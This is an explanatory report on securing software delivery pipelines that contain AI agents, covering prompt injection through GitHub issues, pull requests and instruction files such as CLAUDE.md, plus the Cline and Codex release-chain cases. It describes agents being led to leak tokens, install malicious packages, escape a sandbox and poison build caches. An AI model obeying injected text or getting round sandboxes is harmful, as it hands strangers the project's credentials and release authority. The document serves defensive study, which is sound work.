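# Open problems in securing software delivery pipelines that contain AI agents

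## Delivery pipelines and the agents placed in them

A CI/CD pipeline is a set of automated steps that build, test and release software whenever new code arrives or a related event occurs. In continuous integration (CI), developers regularly merge their work into a shared main branch and machines check the result. In continuous delivery (CD), machines move the checked version towards its users. *AI for DevSecOps* (Fu, Pasuksmit and Tantithamthavorn, 2024), a survey of research arranged by pipeline stage, places these steps in a longer cycle that begins with planning and ends with monitoring the software in use. DevSecOps is the practice of placing security checks within that cycle rather than at its end. Some of these checks are security gates, whose results decide whether a change may proceed.

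Software teams now also place agents in these pipelines to sort bug reports, review and write code, look for security flaws and help with releases. The agents are built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to generate replies. The security problems arise because many of these agents read text that any stranger can submit, while running alongside credentials that can be used to change or publish the product.

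Much of the published research concerns GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and its automation service, GitHub Actions. Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that the service ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026.

### One pull request, from event to release

Suppose a small open-source project publishes a library through a package registry, a public store from which other developers' tools download code. A stranger finds a bug in the library. She cannot write to the project's repository, which holds the code and its history, so she fixes the bug in a fork, a copy of the repository under her own account. She then opens a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers merge her change.

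Opening the pull request creates an event, which GitHub records with fields that include the title and the description. The stranger writes both, and *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this fact. The event starts every workflow that the maintainers have tied to it in a workflow file, which also lists the jobs to run. Each job runs as an ordered series of steps on a runner, normally a temporary machine. A step either executes commands or calls an action, a reusable component that somebody outside the project may have written.

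In a typical test job, the first step copies the proposed code onto the runner. Later steps compile it, check its style and run the project's tests. When the tests run, any code a stranger put into the build scripts or test files executes on the runner.

An agent running in a GitHub workflow may have access to two kinds of credential. GitHub issues each job a workflow token, named GITHUB_TOKEN, which lets the job act on the repository, for instance to post a comment or, with wider permissions, to change files. Maintainers can also store secrets for their workflows to use, often including keys to cloud accounts and package registries (Help Net Security, *Check your GitHub repos*, 2026).

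If the tests pass, a maintainer reads the change and merges it. The merge is a new event, and in many projects it leads to a release workflow that builds the package and uploads it to the registry with a stored key. Everyone who installs the new version then receives the stranger's code. Where releases are fully automatic, merging is the last step that a person decides on before publication.

### Why outsiders' pull requests get no secrets

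A trigger is the entry in a workflow file that ties the workflow to an event. With the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, a trial combination of the proposed change with the project's code. A stranger who opens a pull request therefore controls the workflow file as well as the code under test, and could add a step that sends every stored secret to their own server. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that, to prevent this, a job for a pull request from a fork gets a read-only workflow token and no other secrets, and that approval rules limit how much of the project's computing time strangers can use up. Whatever the stranger's code does, it cannot leak the stored secrets, because they never reach the runner.

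A pull request from a branch of the same repository, however, normally gets the usual secrets, since its author already has write access. RunsOn, a vendor of runners, notes that administrators of a private repository can also allow secrets and write tokens to be sent to workflows triggered by pull requests from forks.

The restriction also stopped harmless chores. A job with a read-only token cannot label a pull request or comment on it, and GitHub (2021) gave this as its reason for adding a second trigger, `pull_request_target`. Both triggers respond to the same activity. They differ in whose files run and with what credentials:

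| | `pull_request`, from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the workflow file | The merge commit, which the outsider controls | The project's default branch, which she does not control |
| Code that the standard checkout step copies | The same merge commit | The default branch |
| Workflow token | Read-only | Can carry write permission |
| Stored secrets | None | Available |

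The second trigger is safe as long as the job never runs the stranger's files, but workflow authors often break that condition. They want to test the proposed code and need a secret to do so, for example to reach a private registry, so they have the checkout step fetch the stranger's version. The next build or test command runs the stranger's scripts with access to the project's token and secrets. Developers call this a "pwn request" ("pwn" is slang for taking over a system), and GitHub traces multiple supply-chain compromises to it. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reports that two security developers at the Python Software Foundation warned in November 2026 that some triggers let anyone online start a workflow that may have access to secrets.

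GitHub tightened its defaults during 2026. In June it released a version of its checkout action that refuses to copy code from forks in the common unsafe cases (GitHub, 2026). It also announced, in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), that from that date it would block the `pull_request_target` trigger in public repositories unless a policy expressly allows it. The block does not cover private repositories or other triggers that run with secrets, such as the one for comments on issues.

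GitHub advises projects that still need `pull_request_target` to let a job inspect a stranger's files as data but never execute them. A careful author can tell the two apart in a conventional script, but the distinction is much less reliable with an agent, because an agent may act on what it reads.

### What agents do in a pipeline

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to read files, run commands and call services. The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, assembles the model's context (everything the model receives as input), loads its instructions and carries out its tool calls. When an agent sorts bug reports, for example, the harness combines the maintainers' task with the text of a report and passes both to the model. The model may then request a tool call, such as a search of the code for a function that the report mentions. The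 harness executes the request on the runner, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

A workflow is agentic if an agent performs at least one of its steps. Maintainers usually add the agent through an action from a model provider, such as Anthropic's Claude Code Action or OpenAI's Codex Action. GitHub's product, Agentic Workflows, became generally available on 28 October 2026. Maintainers describe the task in plain English, and the tool compiles the description into an ordinary workflow file (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). By default, the agent has read-only access and separate jobs do the writing. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), those protections do not cover direct write permissions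 or custom jobs, so security still depends heavily on how each team configures its workflows.

An agent that uses a hosted model also needs a credential to run, because it calls the model provider with a key. A `pull_request` job from a fork has no access to a stored key. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Google's Gemini workflow when they tested attacks against live workflows in *GitInject*. They changed the workflow's trigger to `pull_request_target` so that pull requests from forks could access secrets. A team that wants an agent to review strangers' pull requests automatically has a similar problem, because the job that reads the untrusted text must have access to at least one credential worth stealing.

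Triage is the simplest of the agents' roles. Anyone with an account can usually post an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. A triage agent reads the issue and decides where it belongs. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository that passes the title and body of each new issue to the agent. The agent returns a list of labels, and a second job applies them.

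Review agents read a proposed change and comment on it. GitHub's Copilot now has several AI reviewers examine the same change independently, then combines their findings. In the cheapest tier, four reviewers examine the change, and a comment appears only if enough of them report the same problem, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). In GitHub's tests on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of three dollars a review, compared with 61.3% for the best arrangement with one model. The two models still missed about a third of the critical bugs, which is a reason to treat an agent's approval as weak evidence even when no one is attacking the pipeline.

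Scanning agents look for vulnerabilities in new or existing code. GitHub's older scanner, CodeQL, builds a model of the code and queries it for patterns of vulnerability, while its AI scanning examines how the code behaves and looks for flaws in business logic, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). Repair agents take such findings and propose a fix. Copilot's coding agent scans the code it has written, compares new dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities, searches for exposed keys, and tries to correct any problems these checks flag. Repair generally requires more authority than triage because applying a fix means writing new code to a branch.

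An agent that helps with releases works closest to publication. If it runs in the job that uploads the package, it may share that job's credentials. Vendors are also joining the stages. GitLab (2026) announced in October that its agents could carry a change through review, tests, scans and approvals without waiting between stages.

Agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub data reported in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. That share includes pull requests from agents running outside delivery pipelines. Evidence on agents inside the pipeline is rougher, but Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to just one such action, Anthropic's.

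### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the triage case, the attacker posts an issue that looks like a bug report but includes a passage addressed to the agent, perhaps asking it to repeat some value from the runner in its public reply. The harness puts that passage into the same context as the maintainers' task. The model has to work out from the text which parts are instructions to follow and which are only material to sort, and it can get this wrong.

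Prompt injection resembles script injection, an older fault in which a workflow pastes a stranger's text into a command and the command interpreter executes part of it. Script injection needs the right syntax, and a programmer can prevent it by passing the text strictly as data. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack on an agent works through the meaning of the text instead. Ordinary sentences are enough, so there is no fixed set of dangerous characters to filter out. Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, in which a model's user gets it to break its provider's rules. In prompt injection the attacker is a third party, who may want the agent to take an action that the maintainers have expressly permitted.

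How much harm an attack does depends on what the agent can reach. In 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Isbarov and colleagues apply it to pipelines. An attacker can place an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to send her the private data. This kind of theft fails if the agent has no private data, reads only text the maintainers wrote, or cannot send data off the runner.

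A pipeline agent can easily combine exposure to untrusted input, access to secrets and a way to send data out. It reads issues and pull requests by design, and its job may hold a token and secrets. On a public repository, it can leak data by posting a comment, which is part of a review agent's normal work and which the attacker can read like anyone else. Blocking the runner's other network traffic does not close this channel.

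Isbarov and colleagues call the trifecta the precondition for prompt injection attacks. This seems too strong, because the three conditions are those for stealing data. An attacker can get a review agent to approve a malicious change even if the agent has no access to private data and no way to send data out, as long as the agent's verdict counts in the pipeline. The paper's own scenarios include attacks on an agent's judgement.

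### The attacker, and what makes a problem open

The threat model throughout assumes an outsider who can open issues and pull requests and comment on them, but who cannot push code to the project's repository or read its secrets. She can add any file to her own fork and submit it in a pull request. Wang and colleagues and Isbarov and colleagues both assume almost the same attacker, and that GitHub, the runners and the model provider can be trusted. Isbarov and colleagues also limit their study to workflows that start without a maintainer's approval.

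A November 2026 campaign targeted the same secrets but falls outside the threat model. Help Net Security reports that an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to push malicious code into tens of thousands of repositories, and that the code ran and sent out secrets in more than 1,800 of them. The stolen accounts already had write access to those repositories, so the attacker did not need to deceive an agent. The outsider in the threat model starts without that access, so she can obtain a secret or change the product only if some part of the workflow gives her a privilege she lacked. The question is whether anyone knows how to prevent this.

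A problem counts as open, however often it occurs, when no known method gives a guarantee against it or no accepted test shows that a method works. Pwn requests have done repeated damage, but maintainers know the remedy, which is to keep credentials away from any job that runs a stranger's code. This works regardless of what the code contains, and the remaining work is to get projects to adopt it. No equally dependable rule is available for an agent that has to read a stranger's text and hold a useful credential in the same job. A team can instruct the model to ignore requests inside issues, which may stop many attacks, but this depends on the model following the instruction for every text an attacker could write.

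## How untrusted text gains the pipeline's privileges

When an agent reads an outsider's text in a job that has useful permissions, the workflow may contain a fault that Wang and colleagues call agentic workflow injection. They define it as outsider-controlled text entering a prompt or another input that an agent reads, then influencing the agent or later steps under the workflow's own authority. The outsider affects how the workflow uses the maintainers' permissions without ever receiving them herself.

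An attacker's text can gain the pipeline's privileges in two ways. In prompt-to-agent injection, the text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent takes the harmful action. In prompt-to-script injection, the text shapes a model's answer and a later script acts on that answer, so the attack works even if the model has no tools.

### An issue labeller, line by line

OpenAI's workflow for labelling new Codex issues, described earlier, contained both faults when Wang and colleagues examined it. In plain words, their simplified version of the file gives these orders:

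1. Start whenever someone opens an issue.
2. In a job called "get-labels", run Codex, and let any GitHub user set it off.
3. Give Codex a prompt that asks it to choose labels, followed by the issue's title and body and a request to answer in a fixed format.
4. Save Codex's final message as the output of the job.
5. In a job called "apply-labels", read that output and take the issue's number from the event.
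6. Split the output into single labels and call GitHub's command-line tool to add each one to the issue.

Line 3 opens the prompt-to-agent route. GitHub fills in the issue's title and body before the agent starts, so Codex receives a single text written partly by the maintainers and partly by a stranger. Codex may carry out a request in the stranger's part with any tool its configuration allows. Lines 4 to 6 open the prompt-to-script route. If a stranger gets Codex to answer with a label of her choice, the "apply-labels" job attaches it, even though that job never reads her issue.

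The prompt-to-script route does little harm here. The script takes the issue number from GitHub's own record and handles each label as quoted data, so the stranger can do little more than mislabel her own issue. In Google's example workflow for triage with its Gemini agent, however, the model returned the issue numbers as well as the labels. The workflow checked the labels but did not check that the numbers belonged to the issues under triage, so one malicious issue could change the labels on other issues and pull requests. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100 workflows had adopted this example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after their report.

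A template that GitHub offered to new projects had a more serious fault. It used a model to summarise each new issue and pasted the summary into a shell command that posted it as a comment. A quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early and make the shell run the rest as commands, so an attacker only had to get the model to write such a summary. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues still found the old version in 93 workflows.

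### Script injection without an agent

The last step of that attack, in which a shell executes part of a text, is ordinary script injection, which usually involves no model.

Attackers already exploit such faults automatically. A notice on the site of the security project Openwall (2026) describes a campaign called "hackerbot-claw" that scanned public repositories for insecure GitHub workflows, ran code in them and stole credentials. Its targets included workflows that executed code from forks under privileged triggers and workflows that put unchecked input into inline scripts. In the Akri project, a malicious pull request added a shell command directly to a script that would have executed it on every run, so the attack did not depend on a model misreading anything.

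The remedies differ as well. A maintainer can prevent script injection by putting the stranger's text in an environment variable, a named value that the shell treats as data when the script quotes it properly. *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's report for the security company Aikido, describes how Google's Gemini CLI repository did this with issue titles and bodies, then referred to the variables in the agent's prompt. This protected the shell, but the model still read the stranger's text and could act on it.

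Once an attacker can run commands on the runner, it matters little whether a shell or an agent started them. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a script injection that the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) reported in December 2025. The injection let him run code in a minor repository, which had no impact by itself. He found a route from there to the main repository of Angular, a widely used web framework, by tampering with GitHub's cache of saved build files. Google has since closed that route. Both of the agent attacks on release pipelines described below also use cache tampering, so much of what follows a successful prompt injection predates agents.

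### How many workflows have the fault

To find out how common agentic workflow injection is, Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 reusable actions, most of them from the "AI-assisted" category of GitHub's marketplace. A language model read each action's documentation and recorded whether the action accepts a prompt, whether it returns model-written text and whether it restricts who can trigger it. The researchers checked 100 of these records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They classed 160 actions as agentic and 572 as plain calls to a model. The other 301 used no language model. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions could restrict who triggers them.

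That figure understates how common protection is in practice. Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action are both among the 21, and Anthropic's alone appeared in 5,212 of the workflows the researchers collected. By default, both actions run only for people with write access, according to Daelman. A workflow author can remove the restriction with one setting, as OpenAI did in its issue labeller.

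The researchers then built a tool, TaintAWI, and ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It uses taint analysis, which marks every value an outsider can control and any value the program derives from it. The tool reports a fault if a marked value reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink, without passing an effective guard.

TaintAWI turns each workflow file into a graph that shows where each value goes next. In the Codex labeller, it marks the issue's title and body as untrusted and traces them into the prompt. Because Codex has tools, TaintAWI treats the prompt as a sink and reports prompt-to-agent injection. It then traces the mark through Codex's final message and the output of "get-labels" to the command that edits the issue, where it reports prompt-to-script injection.

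The mark on untrusted text is hardest to follow through a model. An analyst can trace how an ordinary script transforms its input, but cannot tell from a workflow file whether a sentence in an issue will change a model's answer. TaintAWI assumes it can, so it marks everything a model returns after reading marked text. Without this rule, the tool found none of the 419 prompt-to-script cases it had found with it.

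A guard counts only if it keeps outsiders from reaching the agent, for example by checking that the person who set off the workflow is a collaborator. Telling the model to ignore injected requests does not count. The results narrow as follows:

| Stage of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Workflows with a path from outsiders' text to a sink | 881 |
| Paths blocked by an effective guard | 362 |
| Faults reported by TaintAWI | 519 |
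| Faults that the researchers confirmed by hand | 496 |
| Confirmed faults not previously known | 343 |
| Cases chosen for disclosure to maintainers | 187 |
| Cases formally reported | 85 |
| Answers received | 26 |
| Cases accepted or fixed | 24 |

The gap between 187 and 85 arose because the other 102 repositories offered no private way to report a vulnerability. The researchers asked those maintainers to set one up and held back the details.

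In this study, "confirmed" means that the researchers reviewed a report and judged it exploitable under their threat model. They confirmed 496 of the 519 reports this way, but they do not describe attacking the workflows. Their review supports the claim that a stranger can start the workflow and get her text to the sink, but it assumes that the model will then respond as she wishes. They also acknowledge that missing secrets or failing runs could make some paths hard to exploit. The tool's stated precision of 95.6% is therefore the share of its reports that its own developers judged exploitable, not an estimate of how often an attack would succeed. The maintainers' replies are more independent evidence, although they cover fewer than a third of the cases formally reported.

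The name "agentic" also fits the results loosely, because most of the faults are scripts that trust a model's answer. GitHub's AI Inference, which Wang and colleagues class as a plain model call, accounts for 393 of the 496 confirmed cases, and only 103 cases involve prompt-to-agent injection. The old summary template alone produced 93 of the 519 reports (18%), so copying explains part of the total.

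The count probably leaves out some exposed workflows. The researchers found 13 real faults in a sample of 400 alerts that four other tools raised and TaintAWI did not. Some of the 362 guarded workflows may also be less safe than they appear in the table, because a check on who starts an agent does not control whose text the agent reads. If a maintainer asks an agent to look at a stranger's issue, the maintainer passes the check and the agent reads the stranger's text.

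### How a triage agent leaks a key

Aikido calls this pattern of faults PromptPwnd, and the Gemini CLI case shows how an agent with modest tools can leak a credential. Daelman reports that the triage agent had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a workflow token that could write to issues and pull requests. It could print text and view, edit and comment on issues. Aikido's test issue described a broken login button, then added instructions, made to look like extra project guidance, for the agent to copy its credentials into the body of the issue. The agent did so, and on a public repository anyone could have read them.

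The attack worked in Aikido's test, but Aikido used a private copy of the repository and test credentials, so the result is not evidence that anyone stole Google's keys. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Daelman also writes that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but he does not name them, and Aikido sells a scanner for such faults.

One response is to hide credentials from the agent, but this protection has to cover every tool. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action could remove secrets from the environment of Claude's shell commands, but did not protect them from Claude's file-reading tool. The agent could use that tool to open a system file listing a running process's environment, including the key to Anthropic's service. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. Microsoft began this research after noticing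 attempts at prompt injection in public repositories, though these may not have succeeded.

For public triage, Wang and colleagues recommend a different precaution: the workflow should give the agent only the issue number and let it fetch the text with a narrowly limited command. Daelman's tests cast doubt on how much fetching the text this way helps by itself. He reports that when a Claude workflow is open to all users, an attacker can almost always extract a privileged token, even if Claude fetches the attacker's text with its own tools. He gives no count of trials, but the reason is that the model reads the text whether it arrives in the prompt or as the result of a tool call. The protection therefore comes from the limits on the agent's commands. TaintAWI might also miss a workflow that passed only the number, because the prompt would contain no field written by an outsider.

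### The unauthorised Cline release

On 17 February 2026, an intruder published version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool for Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the intruder used a stolen publishing token. The package differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added installation script, which put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Its extensions for code editors were unaffected, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported.

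The most likely route to the token began with a triage workflow that Cline had added on 21 December 2025. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, which put the title of each new issue in a prompt for Claude and gave Claude a shell. The workflow's own token could read the code and write to issues but could not push changes. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could not have altered a release with that token alone.

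An attacker could gain the missing privilege through the cache, where GitHub workflows save downloaded components for later runs to reuse. Workflows that run on a project's default branch share one cache, so Cline's triage workflow shared its cache with the workflow that published a new version every night. A job cannot overwrite a saved entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker who controlled the triage runner could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate entries, then save altered ones under the same names. The nightly release would restore the altered files and run the attacker's code in a job that held the publishing tokens. Those tokens also worked for Cline's regular releases.

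Khan discovered this route and told Cline about it on 1 January. In *Clinejection*, written as adnanthekhan, he describes testing the prompt injection on a copy of Cline's repository with his own model key. The issue title presented installing a helper package as a step Claude had to complete before triage. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. The package's harmful code ran during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect it first.

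There are also signs that somebody tampered with the real pipeline. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly runs failed in a way that Khan recognised as typical of a cache-poisoning tool he had published. On 10 February, an anonymous sender told him they had obtained working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions.

Neither Khan's account nor Cline's post-mortem identifies a GitHub issue that was used in the attack. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious entry point but says the intruder's first step remains unclear. Cline's post-mortem explains the route by describing what an attacker "could" do. Prompt injection as the way in is therefore a well-supported inference, although the token theft and the unauthorised release are established facts.

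Cline's handling of the report also contributed. The company acted only when Khan published his findings on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page that staff checked showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked, and the intruder used it eight days later. Deleting the right token would have prevented this release even if a prompt injection had already exposed it.

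### The Codex release chain

In November 2026, Worty and Madder, two researchers at the security company Depi, published *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, which describes a longer exploit chain that starts from OpenAI's issue labeller. Wang and colleagues had already reported the fault in that workflow and listed OpenAI's response as "acknowledged", while marking most other cases as fixed. Worty and Madder write that they gained control over the publishing pipeline for OpenAI's official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month.

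Antipov (2026) describes the steps of the attack in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab. A prepared issue got Codex to run shell commands in a sandbox, a confined environment that limits access to the network, other processes and files. The researchers escaped through debugging channels that the runner's software exposed in the temporary files folder, and used them to read the memory of the program that manages the job. OpenAI had kept the secrets out of the agent's environment, but that program still had the workflow token and a second token in memory.

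With those tokens, an attacker could prepare a poisoned cache entry for a build workflow with greater privileges. Restoring the cache would bring in a malicious file, which would run during the tests. The last stage relied on a fake release of Codex. When a maintainer deleted it, a workflow prepared by the attacker would start and could obtain a short-lived identity token. Under trusted publishing, npm accepts such a token in place of a stored key.

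Cline had moved to short-lived tokens of this kind after its own incident, so that no long-lasting npm key remained to steal. The Codex chain suggests that this remedy is incomplete, because an attacker who can control a workflow the registry trusts does not need to steal a permanent key.

The demonstration was narrower than Worty and Madder's opening claim. According to Antipov, Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment and did not demonstrate the release of a malicious Codex version. OpenAI's public configuration ran Codex in a read-only sandbox, but Depi tested the escape with a setting that let the agent write to its working folder. The whole chain remains unproven against OpenAI's configuration. There is no sign that anyone infected the official package.

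GitHub had also restricted the cache by then. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that, since June, workflows that outsiders can trigger may read the default branch's cache but no longer write to it. This should stop the route through Cline's triage workflow, which anyone could start by opening an issue. Antipov notes that the poisoning step in the Codex chain now depends on the particular workflow's permissions. The restriction applies to both agents and ordinary scripts, and it holds even if the model follows every instruction in a malicious issue.

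OpenAI fixed the labeller by replacing the agent with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands. The model still reads issues written by strangers, but it can no longer start an attack chain that depends on running a command.

### From one agent run to the next

An attacker's instructions can persist from one agent run to the next. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found this problem in a Codex workflow for finding duplicate issues. An attacker could cause one run to create a malicious file, which then manipulated a second agent.

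This makes the fault harder to find by reading prompts. The second agent's prompt may contain nothing a stranger wrote, while a file in its working folder contains the stranger's instruction. A maintainer would need to treat as untrusted everything the earlier agent could have changed. The shared cache created the same difficulty at Cline, where the nightly release used no text from issues but depended on files that the triage job could replace. If the harness loads such a file as project guidance, the attacker may gain even more authority, which is part of the question of who is entitled to instruct the agent.

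Novee also found ways to get data off the runner. In Claude Code, hidden instructions in an issue could lead to code execution, and a later flaw let an attacker encode stolen data in requests to her own repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In Gemini CLI, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0 let an agent read credentials from the environment of the process that had started it. The vendors have issued fixes, but Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations. Researchers demonstrated these attacks, and SC Media reports no theft by an attacker.

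### Testing the general argument

All of these cases are possible because instructions and data reach the model through one channel, and no training guarantees that the model will keep them apart. Anyone who can write text that the agent reads can therefore use the agent's privileges.

The claim about a single channel holds in every workflow described here. Wang and colleagues recommend that actions provide separate inputs for trusted instructions and untrusted content. The harness could then label each text by its origin, which may help the model tell them apart. But the model still interprets both texts together, so the label informs it without forcing it to comply. A stricter design could keep strangers' text away from any privileged model. The argument would then fail at this point, but the privileged model could no longer do work that requires reading that text.

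The most disputed point is whether training can make models separate instructions from data. Resistance varies by model, and one argument is that newer models recognise and refuse injected instructions far more often than older ones. But one working attack on current models is enough to show that there is no guarantee, and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published one in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the institute's researchers hid instructions in the files of an open-source library and asked coding agents to review it. The attack worked against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and against Codex with GPT-5.5.

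The agents ran in a mode that executes a command without asking the user when an automatic check considers it safe. The hidden text described a script as a normal part of the project's security checks, and the script then launched a malicious program. The attack took place on a user's own machine, so it does not show that the same text would succeed in a pipeline. One successful demonstration also does not establish a success rate or rule out that agents have become much more resistant.

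It does expose a weakness in the reply, because better resistance to suspicious wording does not help a model judge whether to trust the code behind an ordinary request. In this attack and in Khan's test on Cline's workflow, the request the model saw looked routine, and the harmful code was in a file that ran afterwards. A model that refuses every openly malicious request could still agree to install a package or run a project's checks, because developers ask for these things all the time.

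Even a low success rate may be too high for a public repository, because opening an issue takes an attacker almost no effort and a single success may be enough to steal a key. Suppose each malicious issue has a 1% chance of working, independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is only an illustration, since real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent and a flood of strange issues would attract attention.

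Maintainers have the most control over the agent's privileges. OpenAI removed the tools from its labeller, and Cline removed its triage workflows. Less drastic limits also reduce the harm. If a script accepts only labels from a fixed list and applies them only to the issue that started the workflow, a stranger who fully controls the model's answer can only choose the wrong label.

An agent's privileges are hard to determine because the permissions on its token don't include all of them. Cline's triage agent could not push code, but it could write to a cache that the release job trusted. In Depi's tests, the agent's environment contained no secrets, but a program on the same runner had secrets in memory. A maintainer therefore has to consider everything the agent's job can read or change, and every later job that relies on the results.

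Someone who writes text that the agent reads can "borrow" its privileges only when the model follows her instructions, and only to the extent that the job permits or fails to contain. In Cline's post-mortem, Rizwan makes the stronger claim that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is too strong as a prediction about any single issue, because a model may refuse. It is still the safer assumption when deciding what an agent may reach, since maintainers cannot know in advance which text the model will follow.

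## Who is entitled to instruct the agent

Most harnesses give an agent a project's conventions by loading an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, as guidance from the project's owner. A harness finds the file by its name and location, neither of which proves who wrote it. If an outsider can put a file with the right name in the right folder, the model receives the outsider's text with the owner's authority.

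An injection in an issue or pull request description has less authority than one in an instruction file. The harness presents the description as material for the task, so a well-trained model has a reason to refuse a request it finds there. Isbarov and colleagues separate the two problems by where the failure occurs. The model decides whether to refuse a request in a description, but the harness sets the authority of an instruction file before the model reads it. The model can still object to what the file asks for, but it cannot tell an outsider's file from the owner's.

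Vendors cannot simply withdraw the authority of instruction files, because maintainers write them to direct the agent and would have little use for files it could disregard.

### Instruction files inside a pull request

If a stranger adds a CLAUDE.md file to her fork and opens a pull request, the checkout step copies the merge commit, including her file, onto the runner. The harness starts in the checked-out folder and loads the file before the agent looks at the proposed change. The stranger is then instructing the agent that reviews her change, even though no maintainer has merged or read her file.

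Isbarov and colleagues found this design in three vendors' tools. Google's Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and OpenAI's Codex searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md. Anthropic's action tells Claude to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

The `pull_request` trigger protects stored secrets but not the agent's verdict. The stranger could also change that verdict by rewriting the agent's prompt in the workflow file, but a page of coding conventions would probably attract less suspicion than an edited workflow. To steal a stored model key, she still needs a job that uses `pull_request_target` and fetches her files.

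### Running the attacks on real workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a program that tests such attacks on GitHub itself. For each run, it creates a public repository and adds a workflow, source files and any secrets the workflow needs. It places the attack text in a pull request or issue, triggers the event and waits for the workflow to finish. It then examines the result and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for all the model use.

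GitInject scores most attacks by checking for changes on GitHub, such as a token appearing in a public comment. A manipulated review leaves no such trace, because the attack succeeds when the reviewer fails to mention something. A Gemini model therefore judged each of these reviews against a written standard, and the researchers checked every reported verdict themselves.

The study covers eleven attacks. Six use instruction files. For each of the three file names, one attack aims to steal credentials and another to manipulate a review. Four more use the text of pull requests or issues, and the last tries to run up the project's model bill. The researchers ran the attacks against five workflows with agents from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. In 15 of the 23 pairings of an attack with a workflow, the attack succeeded with at least one model. At least one attack that the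 researchers rate as high-severity succeeded against each provider's agent.

Some attacks through ordinary text also succeeded. A Cline agent running GPT-4o mini listed the owner's private repositories after an issue described the request as a routine diagnostic. The attack that ran up the owner's model bill worked against all four providers. With Claude Opus 4.7, a maximum-length pull request description cost the owner $1.11, and the attacker needed only a GitHub account.

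Outsiders could not reach all of these agents under default settings. The results for the Claude and Codex review workflows apply to outsiders only where maintainers have relaxed the usual limits on forks' credentials and on who can start the agent.

### One payload by two routes

A paired test with Google's Gemini CLI gives the clearest evidence that the file's authority matters. Gemini CLI removes its model key from the environment of the commands it starts, but the key remains in the environment of its main process. The researchers wrote a request for the agent to recover the key from there. The request failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when they put it in the pull request description, but succeeded in all five runs on each model when they put it in GEMINI.md.

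The results for nine models show how far this pattern extends. The figures count attacks, each of which the researchers ran five times, and leave out the attack on the model bill:

| Model | Successful attacks through pull request or issue text | Successful attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
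| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven models obeyed the instruction files. Testing both routes on each of these models for credential theft and review manipulation gives 14 comparisons. The instruction file worked in all 14, and the description worked in four.

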